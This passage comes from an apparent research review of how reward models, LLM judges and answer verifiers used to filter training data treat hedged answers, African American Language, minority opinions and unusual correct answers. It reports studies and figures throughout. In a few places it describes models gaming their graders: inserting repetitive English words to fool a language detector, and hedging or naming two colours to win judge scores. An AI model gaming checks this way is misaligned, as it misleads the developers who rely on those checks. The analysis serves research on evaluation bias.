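Even this ideal order would remove most hedges under best-of-n, because a hedged answer could win only if none of the n candidates was both right and plain. Suppose the generator gives a right and plain answer to a question 20% of the time. With 16 candidates, the chance that none is both right and plain is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, so the training data would almost always show a plain answer to a question that the generator usually fails to answer that way. Hedges would survive mainly on much harder questions. If the generator gives a right and plain answer only 5% of the time, the chance rises to 44%. This is a problem when the reward model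 can identify the right answer but the generator can't reliably produce it, because the kept wording then reflects the reward model's ability instead of the generator's.

For the part that is a bias, Fein and colleagues propose a correction that takes fairly little compute. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before computing a score. They averaged the difference between the representations of hedged and plain versions of the same answers to get a direction that stands for hedging, then removed that direction from the representations before the model computed its score. Afterwards the penalty on hedged right answers was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. In the pooled results, the corrected models still scored plain wording higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and scored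 hedged wording higher when they had not.

This looks promising for filters, but the evidence is incomplete. Fein and colleagues tested best-of-64 selection with a similar correction for length, but did not report the same test for hedging. They also did not train a model on answers that a corrected reward model had selected.

### Judges

A judge that can compare an answer with a reference has, in principle, less reason to rely on tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. Its first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer and a human verdict on whether it is right. GPT-4o added common expressions of certainty or doubt to the answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. The judge then decided whether each version was correct.

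Llama-3-8B, a small open model, accepted 95.0% of the correct answers that GPT-4 had written, but only 47.8% of the same answers with a hedge added. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. The larger Llama-3-70B's rate barely changed, from 94.8% to 91.8%, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. The larger model did better within the Llama family, but size does not explain why GPT-4o did so much worse than GPT-4-turbo. The wording of some hedges may have contributed to the rejections. One inserted phrase was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could reasonably treat as a failure to answer.

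EMBER also measured how often each judge accepted wrong answers, so its results can be applied to the 100 answers from the start of this section:

| Filter | Hedged share of kept answers | Wrong, among kept hedged answers | Wrong, among kept plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Perfect verifier | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 12% | 1% |
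| GPT-4o | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 21% | 6% |

Only Llama-3-8B removes many more hedges than a perfect verifier would. Hedged answers would have made up 26% of the answers it kept if it had accepted them at the same rates as plain ones, so its bias halves their share. The other three judges come close to the perfect verifier, partly because they accept some wrong hedged answers. These mistakes preserve some of the link between hedging and error that a perfect filter would erase. A more accurate filter is therefore not automatically better for teaching a model when to hedge, although no developer would want to keep wrong answers just to preserve that link.

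The second part of EMBER tests judges on 823 pairs of responses to instructions. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect response, and the judge has to choose between them without a reference answer. When only the correct response carried a hedge, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing. Llama-3-70B's fell from 88.5% to 72.0%, a much larger drop than it showed with a reference answer. GPT-4o's fell by only 5 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that handles hedges well in one kind of grading will also do so in another.

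In a further experiment, Llama-3-70B chose between responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to them. This comparison is probably closer to a filter's task than a choice between right and wrong answers, since several responses to an instruction may be about equally good.

Newer judges do better, but they vary widely. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of responses that people had compared. They had a language model rewrite the better response to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so, and a second model removed pairs where the rewriting had changed which was better. They then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that flipped. It was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.3%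 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Prometheus-7B did worst, at 68.4%, although its developers had trained it specifically for judging. General-purpose models with strong reasoning did best, which suggests that developers should be careful about using a small specialised judge to save money.

### Do people mark hedges down?

Reward models learn from human preferences, so their bias against hedged answers might come from the human raters. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for this bias in the preference data used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They did not favour expressions of certainty either, which appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones.

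This is a small difference. The two percentages imply that a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time, whereas the reward model's scores imply that a hedged short answer about capitals would win 0.3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but the reward model seems to have turned a slight preference against hedging into a nearly absolute one.

EMBER found no such bias in people. Nine annotators, three for each version of the wording, graded 100 answers against references. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% on answers that expressed certainty and 87.0% on hedged ones.

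The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they gave people different tasks. EMBER's annotators had the reference answer and only had to check whether the content matched it, so a hedge gave them no information they needed. The raters in the preference data had to say which text was better, often without knowing the correct answer, so a hedge was a fair clue that the content might be wrong. Even a rater who knows that both answers are right might reasonably prefer the one without the hedge.

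The preference data may not show a bias against hedging. The hedges occurred naturally, and if the hedged texts were wrong more often, raters who cared only about correctness would still have rejected more of them, as the perfect verifier does. EMBER avoids this problem by changing only the wording, but its human test had only about 300 verdicts for each version and could easily have missed a difference of 4 or 5 points.

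In another experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, participants decided whether to rely on a model's answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty, and on hedged statements only about 10% of the time. So when a filter selects plain wording over a hedge, readers take the answer as confident rather than neutral.

### Hedges that raise the score

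Some judges reward hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, studied VLFeedback, a data set of answers about images rated by GPT-4V. In pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 15%, the preferred answers contained 2,664 hedging expressions and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

About a third of the expressions counted as hedges were forms of "suggest" and "indicate", which often just introduce an inference, as when wet streets suggest recent rain. The ratio is still 1.44 without these words, so they do not explain the result. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for the others. Most of the gap therefore comes from preferred answers that hedged repeatedly.

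As with the human preference data, these hedges occurred naturally. Twelve models wrote the answers, and GPT-4V may have preferred the better models, which might also hedge more. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of style directly by rewriting 96 answers from one model. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening phrase about the visual information in the image, and appended a sentence of filler. Three recent judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the rewritten answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average than the originals, which had averaged between 2.1 and 2.4. They also flagged slightly fewer of the rewritten answers as containing invented details. Because the rewrites added both hedges and padding, the experiment cannot show how much of the increase was due to hedging.

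Still, hedges could plausibly help in long image descriptions. A judge looking for invented objects may treat "there appears to be a dog" more leniently than "there is a dog". A long description makes many claims, so hedging one of them leaves the rest useful, whereas a hedge in a one-line answer about a capital city applies to the whole answer.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images with RL, penalises excessive hedging to stop models from gaming the judge, for instance by naming two possible colours for an object. It multiplies the reward by exp(−c · m), where m is the number of hedges above a quota and c sets the size of the penalty. Longer descriptions get a larger quota, so that occasional honest doubt is not penalised. In a filter, the same penalty would remove the most heavily hedged answers and keep the rest.

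The length and form of the answer seem to matter for reward models too. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leaderboard model, lost 27.1 points of accuracy when Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answers, which were one sentence long. Changes in assertiveness flipped only 6.3% of its correct verdicts in the test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, which used full responses to users' instructions. The two measures differ, and the rewriting in the second test may have been milder, but a full response also gives a reward model much more to judge than tone.

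The kind of hedge probably matters as well. "Appears to be" qualifies one detail, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" casts doubt on the whole answer. Filters may also treat an admission of doubt differently from a vague answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to scientific questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of these pairs, generally because the models favored the vague version more than people did. A filter that penalized admissions of doubt and favored vagueness would remove "I'm not sure, but it was probably 1953" and keep a paragraph that never gives a date. That would be worse than losing hedges alone, since a vague answer commits to nothing and gives the reader no warning of doubt.

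### The judge's instructions

A developer who uses a judge can at least try to write down a policy on hedging. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) generates grading rubrics from the viewpoints of several roles, including an impatient user. The prompt for this role describes someone who resents "hedging excessively", but it also ranks confident-sounding nonsense below an honest "I'm not sure". A rubric with only the first instruction would push the judge against hedging, but with both, the judge has to decide whether a particular hedge is excessive, which depends on whether the answer is really in doubt.

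Criteria that do not mention hedging can still penalise it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers sound more confident without changing its facts, and measured how far judges moved towards it. With an ordinary judging method, the probability of the outcome this change favoured rose by 0.04 to 0.11. With a method whose rubric included qualities such as fluency and authority, it rose by 0.08 to 0.14, apparently because an assertive tone earned points on those qualities. A third method kept the change to 0.02 or less.

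EMBER tested several ways of prompting judges to ignore expressions of certainty and doubt. Some helped, but none solved the problem. A developer could easily check a particular judge by taking answers already known to be right or wrong, adding hedges to half of them, and comparing how often the judge accepts the hedged and unhedged answers.

### A missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published a count of hedges before and after a real filtering run. Liang and colleagues come closest. After they trained a model on the GPT-4V preferences with DPO, its answers contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one benchmark, the share of answers with any hedge rose from 11% to 55%. When they instead labelled pairs from the same pool by how well the image supported each answer, the preferred and rejected answers were almost equally hedged. The choice of scorer evidently matters. But DPO learns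 from the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so the size of the increase cannot be applied to filtered fine-tuning.

It would be easy to count how many hedged answers a filter removes. With all of STAR-1's candidate examples, for instance, one could search for common hedging phrases and compare the share of candidates that contain them with the share among examples the judge passed. Finding the cause would take more work, because someone would have to mark which hedged answers were right, including those the filter rejected, and then compare how often hedged and plain right answers to the same question passed. If they passed equally often, the loss would come from errors and hard questions, as it does with a perfect verifier. If they did not, the filter would be responding to the wording or to something correlated with it.

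## Are minority opinions and dialects filtered out?

A filter may give lower scores to the way a particular group writes, to opinions that few people hold, or to styles that few people like. These are separate problems. A person can express a common opinion in a minority dialect or a rare one in standard English, so evidence of one bias is not evidence of another.

### Dialects

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The study used 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. A program rewrote the prompts and answers using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules that reflect pronunciation, all of which speakers of African American Language had checked. One rewritten prompt was "What my partner iPhone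 PIN?"

All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the rewritten texts. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. A filter built on these models would therefore make somewhat more mistakes on such texts, but those mistakes alone would not remove the dialect from the training data.

A more relevant test is to score the same answer in mainstream English and in African American Language. This is close to best-of-n, where every candidate answers the same prompt. All 17 models gave the African American Language versions lower scores, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all of them scored mainstream English answers higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

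Mire and colleagues got mixed results with 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. Nine models preferred African American Language, six preferred mainstream English, and two had no clear preference. The tweets had no prompts and did not resemble a model's answers, which may explain some of the difference. But the rewritten texts may also have been unnatural. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. So we don't know how large the penalty would be for natural answers in the dialect.

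*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard American English and African American Language. Eight scored the two versions differently, but which version scored higher depended on the topic. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, logic and planning problems scored higher in African American Language, and mathematics showed no clear difference. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Which dialect scored higher also depended on the underlying model's training. A reward model built on a base version of Llama 8B scored standard English 0.41 points higher, while one built on an instruction-tuned version scored African American Language 0.19 points higher.

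Individual words did not explain the differences either. Elle offered single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". The two sets of words differ in many ways besides dialect, but the result is hard to reconcile with a uniform penalty on dialect.

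However, *The Dialect Tax* varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. In best-of-n, a penalty on the question would lower every candidate's score and leave the winner unchanged. But a rule that compares scores across prompts, such as "top five overall", could drop dialect speakers' questions. *Rejected Dialects* is better evidence of what happens to the answers.

Model judges may be harsher on dialect when they compare texts directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three language models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated African American Language more negatively, and the gap was larger when they rated both versions together, although other Llama models did not consistently show this increase. The study used tweets rather than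 answers to prompts, but a developer who uses a judge could reasonably check whether scoring each answer separately reduces the bias.

Judges may mark down dialect answers partly because their training data contained little similar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favor text that is more predictable to them. In *The Dialect Tax*, nine language models assigned the dialect problems a probability about 43% lower per token than they assigned the standard versions.

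### A vote of 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to a contested question and 40% prefer answer B. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a standard reward model fits such data best when its predicted preference for A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A then scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B.

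Now suppose that the generator gives A and B equally often. A always scores higher, so best-of-4 keeps B only when all four candidates are B, which happens 0.5⁴, or 6%, of the time. The outcome depends heavily on the selection rule:

| Selection rule | Share of B in the training data |
|---|---|
| Keep everything above a threshold that both answers pass | 50% |
| Accept each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote | 40% |
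| Best-of-2 | 25% |
| Best-of-4 | 6% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.0015% |
| Keep everything above a threshold that only A passes | 0% |

The reward model in this example makes no error. It has learned exactly how many annotators prefer B, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A vote of 51 to 49 would also leave B with 6% of the data under best-of-4, and so would a vote of 99 to 1. (RL with a KL penalty uses the size of the gap, so its result would depend on the vote.)

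Other differences between the candidates, such as clarity and length, partly protect B. If these differences add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 point to each score, B's share is about 40% under best-of-4 and 33% under best-of-16.

A real reward model may also fail to learn what the minority prefers. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward must fit some groups badly when their preferences differ, and that the fit gets worse for a group as it becomes smaller or more distinctive. They also trained reward models on the choices of two simulated groups of users. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large, while accuracy for the first group stayed near 72%.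 GPT-4 played all the users, with instructions on what each should prefer, so the two groups probably differed more neatly than real people do.

### Real disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two data sets in which several annotators compared the same pairs of answers. Not counting cases where nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one data set and 24% in the other. In a sample of these disagreements that the researchers examined by hand, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt. Errors, including factual ones, played a part in 14% of cases in one data set and 24% in the other.

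An ideal judge would declare more ties when people disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on the first data set picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which annotators agreed. The gaps between ordinary reward models' scores did not distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones either, even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's. The reward model in the 60/40 example, which learns each vote exactly, is therefore more accurate about disagreement than these real ones were.

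Judges also favored certain kinds of answers where people disagreed. When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Both approaches are defensible, but best-of-n with this judge would mostly teach a model to cover several interpretations.

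As a remedy, the researchers trained reward models to predict both how good people would find an answer and how much they would disagree about it. The best versions scored 0.62 on one data set and 0.65 on the other at detecting disputed pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is only a modest improvement, and votes alone may not contain enough information for a much better one. A 60/40 vote could mean that two answers are nearly equal, or that one is much better on average but opinions vary widely. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels such as "good" and "bad" to help distinguish these cases.

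A developer could use predicted disagreement to decide when to keep several answers to a prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suggest removing disputed examples, but doing that to alignment data would discard the contested questions.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether answers to 107 prompts on culturally sensitive topics were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. For 79% of the prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two raters, so keeping only one would have discarded an answer with majority support. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

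The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Raters accepted 65% of all answers. If each rating had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 81% of prompts would have had more than one answer that most raters accepted. The study does show how much a single-winner rule discards when people find most answers acceptable. Keeping every answer that at least two of the three raters accepted would avoid that loss.

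Newer judges may not handle disagreement much better. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human raters on three kinds of software text, such as descriptions of code changes. They measured how well each judge agreed with the human panel, and how well each human agreed with the rest of the panel. Overall, the best judges from earlier studies agreed with the panel less well than the humans did, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those judges. Judges might do better or worse on political or moral advice, which is very different from software text.

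*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models have overlapping biases. This limits how much a developer can reduce bias by averaging several models. The study used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, and compared the results with the views of 60 demographic groups. The models largely agreed on which groups' views they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People in the American South with less formal education were among the best matched, and people with more extreme political views were among the worst. The poor match for people with more extreme views may be partly due to the method, which turns scores into a distribution of opinions. If a reward model scores all the options about equally, that distribution will be furthest from groups whose members mostly agree with each other.

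### Styles that few people prefer

Many of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* were about style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adjust to such preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four versions of the prompt, each suited to one of the answers. In a task about armed robbery, one version asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Zhou and Li checked that the answers to mathematics and coding tasks were correct, so that the comparison would depend on style.

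A reward model that always favored the same style, whatever the request, would choose correctly in 50% of pairs and pick the best of four answers 25% of the time. The highest scores among the 24 systems tested were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on choosing among four. Filters built on the best systems would often keep an answer in the style the user wanted, but when choosing among four they would still keep one in the wrong style about half the time. Rephrasing the request also changed the rankings, and the reward model that did best on pairs ranked all four answers in the same order across three paraphrases of a prompt only 58% of the time.

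Language models wrote all the prompts and answers in RMGAP, and real users may express themselves differently. But RMGAP's prompts indicated the preferred style. Most real prompts give fewer clues about that style, so a filter defaults to whichever style it generally scores highest.

### Unpopular, false or harmful?

A developer could reply that a filter should reject some minority answers. An opinion may be rare because it rests on a false claim, and an answer may be unpopular because it is abusive. Chua and colleagues accept this but point out that a low score alone does not show whether an answer is invalid or is valid but lost the vote.

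A reward model trained only on factual accuracy can still favor one political side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports on reward models trained on truthfulness data with explicitly political content removed. In 11 of 12 cases, the models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics. The left-leaning statements may have been more often accurate, or the models may have learned to associate truth with a political style. Finding out would require checking the factual claims in each pair.

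A study of minority opinions would need answers that take opposing positions but match in accuracy, tone, length and quality of argument, along with a false version of each answer. A filter that rejected the false versions on both sides, but accepted the sound answers on one side more often, would be biased against the other opinion. A study of dialects should keep the prompt and meaning the same and have speakers of the dialect write the answers. A study of styles should keep correctness the same and make the user's preference clear.

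The study would also need enough raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on hate speech labels, acknowledges that three annotators are too few to separate real differences in judgement from noise, because one of them may have misread the post. Asking the same people again later would help identify such mistakes. Researchers also need the individual votes, which developers do not always publish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2, one of the two preference datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, originally included only average scores, and that most developers disclose little about who their annotators are.

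Choosing disputed examples can distort the comparison between a judge and people. If researchers select examples on which a panel disagreed, the panel members' measured agreement on them will be low partly because of that selection, and a judge may look better than the people. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, they reproduced this apparent advantage on descriptions of code. For descriptions of code changes, which six people had rated, they limited the distortion by using three raters to find the disputed examples and the other three to measure agreement.

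Researchers should use the same selection rule as the developer, because best-of-n can remove many examples of a minority opinion or dialect from the training data even when their average score is only slightly lower.

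## Are unusual but valid answers filtered out?

A valid answer can be rare for reasons unrelated to opinion or dialect. The generator may write a correct result in an odd notation, fix a bug in an unexpected place, or compare time to a glacier when almost every other answer compares it to a river. Researchers can check whether a filter wrongly discards such answers when the question has a right answer, but for questions with many good answers they have to rely on people's ratings, and the evidence is less clear.

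### Right answers marked wrong

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted correct math answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based answer matcher, rejected about 226,000 answers that followed the required format. Two language models then compared each of these with the reference answer. Both models accepted about 87,000 of them (38.5%), which the paper counted as correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of those by hand and found one error.

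The most common cause of false rejections was that either the reference or the generator's answer contained words as well as symbols. The next most common was a difference in formatting, such as a missing space, followed by a difference in notation, such as a generator writing the interval (2, ∞) where the reference has x > 2.

The 38.5% is the share of the verifier's rejections that were mistaken. The effect on the training data depends on the share of right answers that the verifier rejected, which is much smaller. The generator wrote roughly a million answers, of which the verifier accepted at most about 775,000. It therefore rejected about 10% of the right answers if all the accepted ones were right, and a little more if some were wrong.

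*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accepted were right, but the matchers accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. A filter built on these matchers would therefore discard about one in ten right answers in mathematics and about half in science. Someone who inspected only the mathematics answers it kept would find almost no errors.

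A matcher's settings can matter as much as the choice of matcher. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. So a filter could lose 5% or 46% of right answers in unexpected forms, depending on a setting that the developer may never have looked at.

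False rejections may also be more common on hard problems. One verifier in the survey, working without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. This would worsen the shortage of hard prompts that filtering for correctness already causes.

### Verifiers that models write

Many tasks for AI agents have no ready-made verifier, so developers may ask a model to write one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 222 such tasks. Each model received the task's instructions and had to write a program that would pass every valid solution and fail the rest. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen, including valid alternatives to the standard one.

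Depending on which model wrote them, the programs rejected 79.2 to 96.3% of invalid solutions but passed only 21.1 to 70.2% of valid ones. Programs by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, passed 67.4% of valid solutions. Across all models, the programs passed an average of 79.2% of valid solutions for tasks that only required the right function calls, 40.2% for code repairs, and 27.7% for tasks that changed the state of a system, such as a bank's records.

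In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools. The task allowed a harmless query for looking up a customer's disputes, but the list left it out. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the test set. Astra had tried the verifier on its own sample solution, but that solution did not use the query.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 87.9 to 96.0% of false rejections came from programs that failed every solution to a task, valid or invalid. A developer could catch such a program by testing it on one solution known to be valid. A program that accepts only one kind of valid solution would be harder to notice. Some programs that GPT-5.5 wrote to check code repairs required particular contents or a change in a particular place, and rejected other valid repairs before testing whether they worked. If a filter like that let any repairs through,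 the training data would show only one way to fix each bug.

### Giving rejected answers a second look

A developer could replace fixed rules with a language model, but that would introduce other mistakes. On one mathematics test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

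Xu and colleagues combined the two. They fine-tuned a small language model, TinyV, on 159,000 examples of answers labelled right or wrong, including artificial ones with changed formatting or notation. During training, Prime Verifier checks every answer first, and TinyV checks only those it rejects, which saves computing time. TinyV can therefore restore right answers and cannot cause new false rejections, but it can accept wrong answers that Prime Verifier's rules had correctly rejected.

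They tested TinyV in RL rather than in filtered fine-tuning. It raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and added about 6% to the resources needed for training. Nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to verify. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks it changed by about a point, falling on one of them. But Prime Verifier graded those three benchmarks, so any right answers in forms it does not recognise would have counted as wrong.

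A developer might try to avoid the problem by using only questions with simple answers, such as plain numbers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions, and the resulting model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the other two models.

### Random and systematic rejections

If a filter wrongly rejects correct answers at random, the developer needs more samples, but the mix of correct answers does not change. The mix can change when the errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on something about the question or the answer, such as its notation.

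In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones in RL. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task that a program can check perfectly, and added errors to the program's verdicts. Randomly rejecting 50% of right answers slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy, and so did randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers. Systematically rejecting right answers that contained a common marker for displayed equations had much the same effect. The models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic.

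The most extreme verifier rejected any answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its text. Both models became more accurate, but only after a longer delay.

For accuracy, these systematic rejections were not much worse than random ones. But they also changed how the models answered, which random rejections would be unlikely to do. An accuracy benchmark would not show this change, yet developers often use alignment data to teach a model how to answer.

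Real false rejections may reduce accuracy more than Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggest, since in *TinyV* they also lowered the final score on questions that are hard to verify. One likely reason for the difference is that Egashira and colleagues' rules always left the models some acceptable way to write a right answer. If a reference answer has wording the matcher can't handle, every right answer to that question may fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Egashira and colleagues make a similar point about a verifier that rejects every answer from one subject area.

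At first, filtered fine-tuning with the English-rejecting verifier probably wouldn't produce a model that answers in Chinese, because there would be almost nothing to train on. Suppose the generator answers 20% of problems correctly, as the two models did at the start, and one in 1,000 of its right answers is not in English. Out of 160,000 samples, the filter would keep about 32. All 32 would train the model to avoid English, but a developer would surely notice that the filter had removed the rest. RL got past this stage because each small increase in accepted answers gave the next step more to learn from. The trick with repetitive English words would also be less likely to appear, since a filter could keep such answers only if the generator already wrote some by accident.

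A milder error is more worrying because it would be easy to miss. Suppose that 20% of right answers use an uncommon notation and the verifier rejects half of those. The filter still keeps 90% of all right answers, so nothing seems wrong, but the uncommon notation falls to 11% of the answers kept. A single round of filtered fine-tuning would train the model toward that 11% share. RL keeps sampling from the updated model, so the share could keep falling until the notation had nearly vanished.

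### Questions with many good answers

A request for a motto or a metaphor has no reference answer, so false rejections can't simply be counted. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, instead tested whether filters' scores match people's judgments of which answers are better. They took 50 open-ended prompts based on real chatbot conversations, selected ten pairs of answers to each, and had 25 people compare every pair. They also scored the answers with six reward models and with two judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each under two sets of instructions.

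The table gives rank correlations between some of these scores and the human preferences. A correlation of 1 means that a model ordered the pairs exactly as people did, and 0 means no relation. The last column covers the 60% of pairs that people most often called similar in quality.

| Filter | All 500 pairs | 300 pairs most similar in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.205 |
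| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.154 |
| Skywork 27B reward model | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| QRM 27B reward model | 0.054 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o as judge (overall quality) | 0.239 | 0.179 |

Correlations also fell on the 65% of pairs that people disagreed about most, to 0.169 for the Tulu model and 0.108 for the INF-ORM model.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges are poorly calibrated to people when answers are similar in quality or opinions differ. Part of the drop in correlation would probably happen with any imperfect filter, because when people see little difference between two answers, there is little preference to predict and small errors in the scores matter more. The low correlations on all 500 pairs seem to me stronger evidence than the drop. A much simpler score, based on how predictable each answer is to an ordinary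 language model, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 across 56 language models, and five of the six reward models fell below that range.

A filter removes unusual answers disproportionately when it consistently ranks them below other answers of similar quality. A low correlation does not by itself show that this is happening, because a filter that ranks two equally good answers more or less at random will keep each about half the time. Testing for it would require labeling the unusual answers among those of similar quality and comparing how often the filter keeps them with how often it keeps the rest.

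### How varied are the candidates?

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that generators often give similar answers to the same open-ended prompt. If a generator gives nearly the same answer every time, the filter has few unusual ones to remove. Jiang and colleagues had each model write 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers drawn at random from different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They also reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

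Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three parts of this work. First, they labelled 2,150 of the original metaphors and found one dominant idea instead of two. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% and many other comparisons were also rare.

Second, they argue that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format. Even when two such answers expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20 to 32% of cases. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so this stricter comparison still supports part of the original finding. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts are.

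The third dispute is over whether the remedy requires changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt, for example by asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, made the answers more varied by their measures.

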